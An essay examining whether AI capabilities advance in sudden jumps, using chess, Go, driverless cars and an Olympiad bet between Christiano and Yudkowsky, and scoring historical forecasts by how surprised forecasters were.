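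Protein structure prediction is a similar case. Epoch AI lists AlphaFold 2 at 3.0 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 80 times as much as trRosetta, a leading program that university researchers had published a year earlier. DeepMind again had far greater resources than the small groups already in the field, and again went far beyond the earlier trend.

Yudkowsky replied that advanced AI may behave more like a single innovation than like an industry. An industry's output grows fairly smoothly because it is the sum of many products and improvements, but an innovation may do almost nothing until it is complete. His example was an artificial organism that can copy itself. Someone with 95% of the necessary technology would get less than 10% of the effect, because an organism that can't quite reproduce doesn't spread.

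Yudkowsky also doubted that investors would invest early enough to make progress smooth. That week, stock markets were falling over the debts of Evergrande, a Chinese property company, although he had read about its troubles weeks before. He thought markets had also reacted late to the coronavirus and the American mortgage crisis. If traders react late in markets that almost anyone can enter, he saw no reason to expect the few companies able to invest in AI to act sooner. The Evergrande example was weak, since Yudkowsky conceded that a 2% fall is close to noise.

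Christiano argued that innovations usually start small. He pointed out that the Wright brothers' aeroplane had to improve a great deal before it mattered economically, and that more people invested in it as it improved. He regarded the atomic bomb as close to the most extreme case in history, and even that took years of work and tens of billions of dollars in today's money. By Carey's figures, the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, cost almost 1% of American economic output at its peak.

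### The argument tested on the four cases

Self-driving cars cost far more to develop than the other three systems combined, yet a public driverless service took fifteen years to arrive after Stanley's win, so money alone doesn't produce a sudden jump. The slow progress fits Christiano's view in one respect, because several rich companies were competing and none could easily outspend the rest. But it can't confirm his view, because driving was also harder to test. DeepMind could produce 29 million games in 40 days, while a car company has to wait for rare events on real roads.

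Cruise and Waymo are also examples of how poorly spending may predict results. Both received more than $10 billion, but Cruise's owner, General Motors, gave up on driverless taxis while Waymo was expanding. The field's history also supports Yudkowsky's complaint about investors. Daimler lost interest after Dickmanns's successful drives of the 1990s, and Google started its project only in 2009. But this late investment was followed by gradual improvement rather than a leap.

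Watson is a clearer test. IBM's larger effort brought almost no progress until the team adopted DeepQA, which favours Yudkowsky's view because a larger budget was not enough without a better design. But the three years of small additions that followed look much more like the industry Christiano describes.

Deep Blue fits the effort argument well, although its advantage was in hardware rather than staff. Its developers didn't need a new kind of search, and its lead of roughly eight years over commercial programs is about what one would expect when a company pays for speed its competitors can't afford.

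In Go, effort and innovation are harder to separate. Hardware alone did little for the older kind of search, so DeepMind needed better methods to make use of its money. KataGo later needed far less compute, so DeepMind did not strictly need to spend as much as it did. But its large team had the resources to replace its failed first value network with one trained on millions of new games. Most plausibly, Go needed a new idea, and DeepMind's resources made it possible to find and develop one quickly. This supports Christiano's explanation of why the jump occurred in Go rather than in a more crowded field, and Yudkowsky's account of what the jump looked like.

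### What this implies for general AI in 2026

AlphaGo Zero was an outlier, costing about $10 million. In 2024, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected developers to spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year, according to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024). A newcomer would have needed $10 billion to outspend such a run tenfold. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) found that the cost of the largest runs was almost tripling each year.

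The leading companies are also closer in the amount of compute they use than DeepMind and its rivals were in 2017. In Epoch AI's table, the largest training run up to September 2025 is for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest by any other company is for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The difference is a factor of 2.4, compared with more than ten for the AlphaGo systems. The comparison is incomplete because companies no longer publish enough about many of their models for anyone to estimate the compute.

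In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, a company with ten times as much compute as its competitors would be about two years and five months ahead. To get that much compute, it would have to buy chips that its competitors also want, so spending alone is unlikely to produce a jump in general AI like the one in Go.

A company can also get ahead without spending more. In 2018 OpenAI pointed out that companies used most of their neural-network hardware to run finished systems and could move some of it to training. A company could therefore make a training run much larger without buying new chips, although it would have less capacity for its customers. A better method could also spread quickly through hardware that companies already own. The effort argument applies less to that kind of jump, since large budgets don't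 guarantee that competitors will find the same idea.

A company with billions of dollars' worth of chips can direct a small share of them to a narrow task that only a few researchers have worked on, as DeepMind did with Go. As the leading companies acquire more chips, they can do this for more neglected problems.

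## What people predicted before each event

Dated forecasts show whether an event seemed sudden to people watching at the time. Some are judgements about what seems likely, and others are extrapolations of a measured trend. Studies of forecasting generally favour extrapolations, as Brundage notes, but the record is more mixed for the four cases and the Mathematical Olympiad.

### Chess forecasts

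In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would surpass people at chess within ten years. He and his colleague Allen Newell published the prediction the following year. Simon was relying on judgement, since there was hardly any record of progress to extrapolate from. It took 40 years. AI Impacts gives a 1957 chess program an Elo rating of about 800. To reach Kasparov's later level by 1967, programs would have had to gain about 205 points a year, but they actually gained about 50 a year.

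David Levy, a Scottish chess master, was more cautious. In 1968 he bet John McCarthy, another founder of AI, £500 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. Other researchers joined the bet, and Levy won it in 1978 by beating the program Chess 4.7 by 3½ to 1½. In 1989 he lost 4–0 to Deep Thought.

In the late 1970s, the developers of an earlier program in the Chess 4 series thought it played like an average tournament player, rated 1400 to 1600. When they moved it to a supercomputer, it won a tournament among players rated 1800 to 2000. Hsu recalls in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) that the nearly constant gain in rating from each extra ply of search first made him believe a machine could reach the world champion's level.

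This pattern was more useful for predicting how much speed the team needed than when they would have it. In 1990 Hsu and his colleagues wrote that they might beat Kasparov as early as 1992. That was five years too early, mainly because the new chip took so long to design. In a book also published in 1990, Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and technology writer, used the rise in ratings to predict a computer champion by 1998.

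People could have made a similar prediction from the Swedish ratings. The leading program gained 507 points from 1984 to 1990, or about 85 a year. At that pace it would have reached Kasparov's record rating of 2851 in 1999. Progress slowed, and programs on the list didn't reach that level until 2006, but Deep Blue, with IBM's special hardware, reached it in 1997. The extrapolated date falls between these two, so people who followed the ratings had little reason to be astonished by Deep Blue.

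### Go forecasts from a hundred years to four

Predictions about Go varied much more. The errors below are measured from March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

| Year | Forecaster | Kind of forecast | When a computer would beat the best players | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Piet Hut, astrophysicist | Judgement | In a hundred years, perhaps later | About 80 years too late |
| 2007 | Feng-hsiung Hsu | Extrapolation of hardware | By 2017 | None |
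| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita, Go programmer | Extrapolation of playing strength | 2015 | One year too early |
| 2014 | Rémi Coulom, author of Crazy Stone | Judgement | About 2024 | Eight years too late |
| 2014 | Nick Bostrom, philosopher | Extrapolation of grades | About 2024 | Eight years too late |
| 2015 | Michael Bowling, AI researcher | Judgement | By 2020 at the latest | None |

Hut, who played Go, gave his estimate to a reporter shortly after Deep Blue's win. The reporter recalled it in a 2016 New York Times article, which the Deccan Herald reprinted. A simple extrapolation would have been far more accurate. Programs had improved by 16 grades in 19 years, to about 6 kyu, and the best professionals were about 15 grades stronger. At the same pace, programs would have reached the professionals' level in about 18 years, in 2015.

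Much of that near-perfect result was luck. Programs hardly improved for the next nine years and then improved much faster than before, so the two errors roughly cancelled out. Handtalk's loss with 20 handicap stones showed that the starting grade was also doubtful. A forecaster in 1997 should have allowed for an error of decades, though a hundred years would still have looked too long.

Hsu predicted the right date but the wrong method. He assumed that a Go machine, like Deep Blue, would have to search 12 plies ahead. Alpha-beta pruning would leave about 14 moves per ply, and Hsu wanted to add null-move pruning, in which the program skips a turn in its search and drops the line if its position is still good after the opponent has moved twice in a row. Used repeatedly, this would cut the 14 moves to about four, so Deep Blue's speed would be enough for 12 plies. But to judge a single final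 position, the machine might have to examine up to a million more positions to find out which groups of stones could survive.

Hsu's Go machine would have to be about a million times as fast as Deep Blue. He expected a factor of 100 each from putting a better machine on one chip, combining 480 such chips, and ten more years of progress in chipmaking. AlphaGo won within those ten years, but this is weak evidence for his reasoning, because AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue and relied on the Monte Carlo search that Hsu had expected to matter little.

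Yamashita's extrapolation was the most accurate of those based on the programs' own strength, though its timing helped. It dates from 2011, when the rapid gains from Monte Carlo tree search were still recent. Brundage points out that Yamashita would probably have chosen a later date after the slowdown of the following years.

Bostrom used nearly the same evidence when he wrote in *Superintelligence* that amateur programs were gaining about one dan a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade. But in March 2014, Crazy Stone beat a top professional with a four-stone handicap. At one stone a year, it would have needed about four more years to close that gap, not ten. Bostrom may have counted each professional dan as a full grade, although it is worth only about a third of a stone. If so, most of his error came from misreading the scale rather than from failing to foresee AlphaGo.

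Coulom made his estimate at the event where Crazy Stone won that game, and added that he did not like making predictions. He knew the programs better than almost anyone, but they had also needed a four-stone handicap in 2012, so he had just seen two years of little visible progress.

### Whether experts really expected another decade

People said from the start that AlphaGo had come a decade early. DeepMind made the claim in its paper, and CNRS News' *Human vs Machine* repeated it on the eve of the match with Lee. Hassabis was less definite when he announced the result. According to Science News' *Machine triumphs in strategy game*, he said many researchers had expected it to take another five or ten years.

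Brundage argues that the claim rests on a few quotations, especially Coulom's, and that nobody had rigorously surveyed expert opinion. A Big Think article drew on the magazine piece that quoted Coulom and presented his opinion as a consensus, saying that "experts predict" at least ten more years.

Other specialists had been more optimistic. Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a form of poker, told Brundage at a conference in early 2015 that success at Go would take five years at most. Around the same time, people at a meeting of game AI experts generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, MIT Technology Review ran a headline in December 2014, ten months before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, that neural networks "Look Set to Thrash the Best Human Go Players".

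Brundage's counterexamples are also few, and he collected them after the result. Coulom's opinion deserves more weight than a casual remark because he had helped invent the leading method. Brundage concedes that some AI experts were surprised.

Go players were more surprised than AI researchers. Hajin Lee, secretary general of the International Go Federation, told Scientific American that she had thought the challenger must not know how strong top players were, but "it was I who had no idea how strong the computer was". Lynn, writing while AlphaGo led 2–0, recalls that leading professionals, including Lee Sedol, had been confident of an overwhelming human victory. They knew how strong human players were, but most of them had never played the program.

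Even people who had seen the relevant research could miss its significance. In a January post in the Go forum thread *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, Uberdude (2016) recalled that a year earlier players had discussed a network that predicted 55% of expert moves, but doubted that such accuracy would translate into playing strength.

### The odds before and after the Fan Hui result

Forecasting websites recorded numbers at the time, which avoids the problem of selective quotation. On 22 December 2015, five weeks before DeepMind's announcement, Metaculus opened Adrian's *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015). By 1 March, when it closed, 131 people had made forecasts, and their combined probability was 90%. According to *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), it had been 30% before the Fan Hui result became public. (The October match itself didn't clearly count,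 because the question was about 2016.)

The question page doesn't display the earlier figure, but its score allows a check. When an event happens, a forecast of probability p earns

score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

averaged over the time the question was open. A constant 50% earns zero and a constant 90% earns 85. Metaculus gives the crowd −4.4, so its forecast must have been low for a long time. If it stayed at one level until the announcement on 27 January and at 90% afterwards, the earlier level was about 27%. This is only a rough reconstruction, but it supports the reported 30%.

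A 30% chance within one year suggests a much shorter wait than another decade. If the chance stayed at 30% every year, a win would be more likely than not within two years. Someone who gave a 50% chance of a win within ten years would have given about 7% for 2016, assuming an equal chance each year. The crowd's forecast therefore supports Brundage's argument, but the forecasters already knew that Google and Facebook were working on Go, and the question required only a win against any professional, not against the best one.

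Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) opened on 2 February, and forecasters began to favour AlphaGo a week later. The day before the first game, they gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance of winning the match, and forecasters on Metaculus gave it 64%. The Good Judgment Open question stayed open after AlphaGo had begun to win, so its final probability of 98% is not a useful forecast of the match.

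Yudkowsky later remembered that superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, had given AlphaGo only a 20% chance. This doesn't match the crowd's figure if he meant forecasters in general. But at least one superforecaster on Good Judgment Open gave 8% when others were above 60%. When asked, the forecaster said the number was partly chosen with the site's scoring system in mind.

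Brundage also extrapolated for this match, extending the results of DeepMind's hardware tests from two seconds a move to the equivalent of about five minutes. He estimated AlphaGo's rating at roughly 3,500 points, about Lee's level, without counting any improvement in the program. He published the estimate the day before the match and gave AlphaGo a very good chance of winning.

After the first two games, forecasters may have gone from underestimating AlphaGo to overestimating it. On Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?*, they gave Lee a 25% chance, and he won the fourth game. A single outcome can't show that 25% was wrong, but forecasters had few games from which to judge AlphaGo's weaknesses.

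### Driverless cars arrived later than promised

The best-known forecasts about driverless cars erred in the opposite direction. Most came from companies that wanted investors and customers.

| Date of promise | Company | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | Tesla | A car would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | No such drive by then |
| August 2016 | Ford | Cars without a steering wheel in ride services by 2021 | Ford's self-driving venture closed in 2022 |
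| November 2017 | General Motors | Driverless taxis in big cities in 2019 | Public service began in 2022 and the company stopped funding it in 2024 |
| April 2019 | Tesla | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | None in 2020 |

Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area. The promises were further off about how quickly driverless taxis would spread than about when the first one would appear.

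Extrapolation would not necessarily have helped. Stanley, the car that won the 2005 desert race, went from about 1 mile between failures to 20 in seven months. If that pace had continued, it would have reached 265,000 miles, the average distance between human drivers' injury crashes, in the spring of 2007. But the trend came from one kind of terrain and covered only the easiest improvements. Nobody had a scale for driving like the chess rating system, which applied to beginners and champions alike.

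The roboticist Rodney Brooks was among the best-known sceptics. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, which he reviews every New Year's Day. He predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point, even within a limited area, before 2032. In his January 2025 review he acknowledged that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked like this, about eight years earlier than he predicted. He objected that people still helped the cars remotely and that the cars were less flexible than human drivers about where they stopped.

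Brooks was right that the companies' timetables were unrealistic, but he was too pessimistic about what followed. Whether his prediction failed depends partly on how much remote help a car can have and still count as driverless. "Driverless" turned out to be a poor definition for a milestone forecast, which needs one that still works years later.

### The odds of an Olympiad gold medal

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a prediction on which their views of AI progress clearly differed, and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. In November 2021 they discussed the chance that an AI would win gold by 2025. Christiano published the terms of their bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in early 2022. He put the chance of a win at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more.

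Christiano expected the hardest problems to be especially difficult for machines, and put the chance of solving the hardest one in any of the four contests at 4%. He thought gold was more likely because a contestant can sometimes earn it with four of the six problems, and in a lucky year a program might solve several by mechanical methods. One commenter, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, thought Christiano still underestimated this possibility, because ordinary algebra programs could already solve most of the geometry problems.

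Others gave very different odds.

| Forecaster | Date | Chance of gold by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in a tournament | 2022 | 2.3% |
| Specialists in the same tournament | 2022 | 8.6% |
| Christiano | 2021–22 | 8% |
| Yudkowsky | 2021–22 | At least 16% |
| Traders on the prediction market Manifold | Early 2022 | 40–58% |

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament. The market had just opened, and the lower price came from a commenter on Christiano's article who thought 58% was far too high. Early odds like these are unreliable because few traders want to lock up money for almost four years to correct a price, but they were still the closest to what happened. People later grew more confident, and *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* records a private bet on success.

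On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced a gold-level result. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company's description of the conditions: two sessions of four and a half hours, with no tools or internet access. The deadline was in some doubt because Yudkowsky had spoken of the end of 2025. Christiano said in a comment on the market's page, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he had meant a system built before the contest. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the outcome.

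### How far one result should move a reader

The standard way to weigh such a result is to compare the probabilities that the two forecasters gave it:

new odds = old odds × (Yudkowsky's probability / Christiano's probability)

Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold a 16% chance and Christiano had given it 8%, a ratio of two to one. A reader who had trusted both men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, or 67% to 33%. A reader who had favoured Christiano by three to one should now favour him by only three to two. A doubling of the odds is called one bit of evidence. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92% to 84% in Christiano's favour, or about an eighth of a bit.

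One bit of evidence doubles the odds, so a reader who began by trusting both forecasters equally would need more than four independent results of this strength to reach 95% confidence in one of them. A commenter thought even a doubling was far too large, because neither man had studied the question for long. Christiano largely agreed that a small update would be reasonable, since the bet compared a few hours' thought by each man rather than two whole theories.

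He also said in advance that a gold medal would reveal little about gradual progress in general, because Olympiad performance had almost no trend to extrapolate and few people had invested in machine proofs. Even his own view therefore allowed for a jump. The two men's views also overlapped. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gave about a one-third chance to a fast takeoff, a very rapid rise of advanced AI.

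Christiano wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI (AI with an enormous effect on the world) by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff (a particularly abrupt rise) from 30% to 50%. Both changes roughly double the odds, so he treated the medal as about one bit of evidence on these questions too.

AI's path to gold fits Christiano's general view better than it fits the odds he gave. Google DeepMind's systems had come within a point of gold a year earlier, so anyone watching had warning. Christiano had said beforehand that a silver medal would not count for either side.

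### Surprise depends on the forecaster

The formula that measures evidence can also measure surprise. If someone gave an event probability p and it happened, the surprise is log₂(1/p) bits. That is one bit for an event given a 50% chance and two bits for an event given a 25% chance.

| Event | Forecaster | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program beats a Go professional in 2016 | Someone who expected another decade | 7% | 3.9 bits |
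| | Metaculus, before the Fan Hui news | 30% | 1.7 bits |
| An AI wins Olympiad gold by 2025 | Superforecasters | 2.3% | 5.4 bits |
| | Christiano | 8% | 3.6 bits |
| | Yudkowsky | 16% | 2.6 bits |
| | Manifold traders, at the lower price | 40% | 1.3 bits |

The same Olympiad gold medals were about four times as surprising to the superforecasters as to the traders. DeepMind's staff had known about Fan Hui's defeat since October, so the announcement in January could not have surprised them. How surprising a result is therefore depends as much on what the forecaster knew and assumed as on how fast the technology moved.

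A forecaster's surprise is better evidence of a jump when the forecaster had followed a suitable measure and had a good record on similar questions. Coulom's surprise at AlphaGo is therefore much more informative than Hut's. A lack of surprise needs the same scrutiny, since Hsu would have had little reason to be surprised by the date of AlphaGo's win but good reason to be surprised by how it played.
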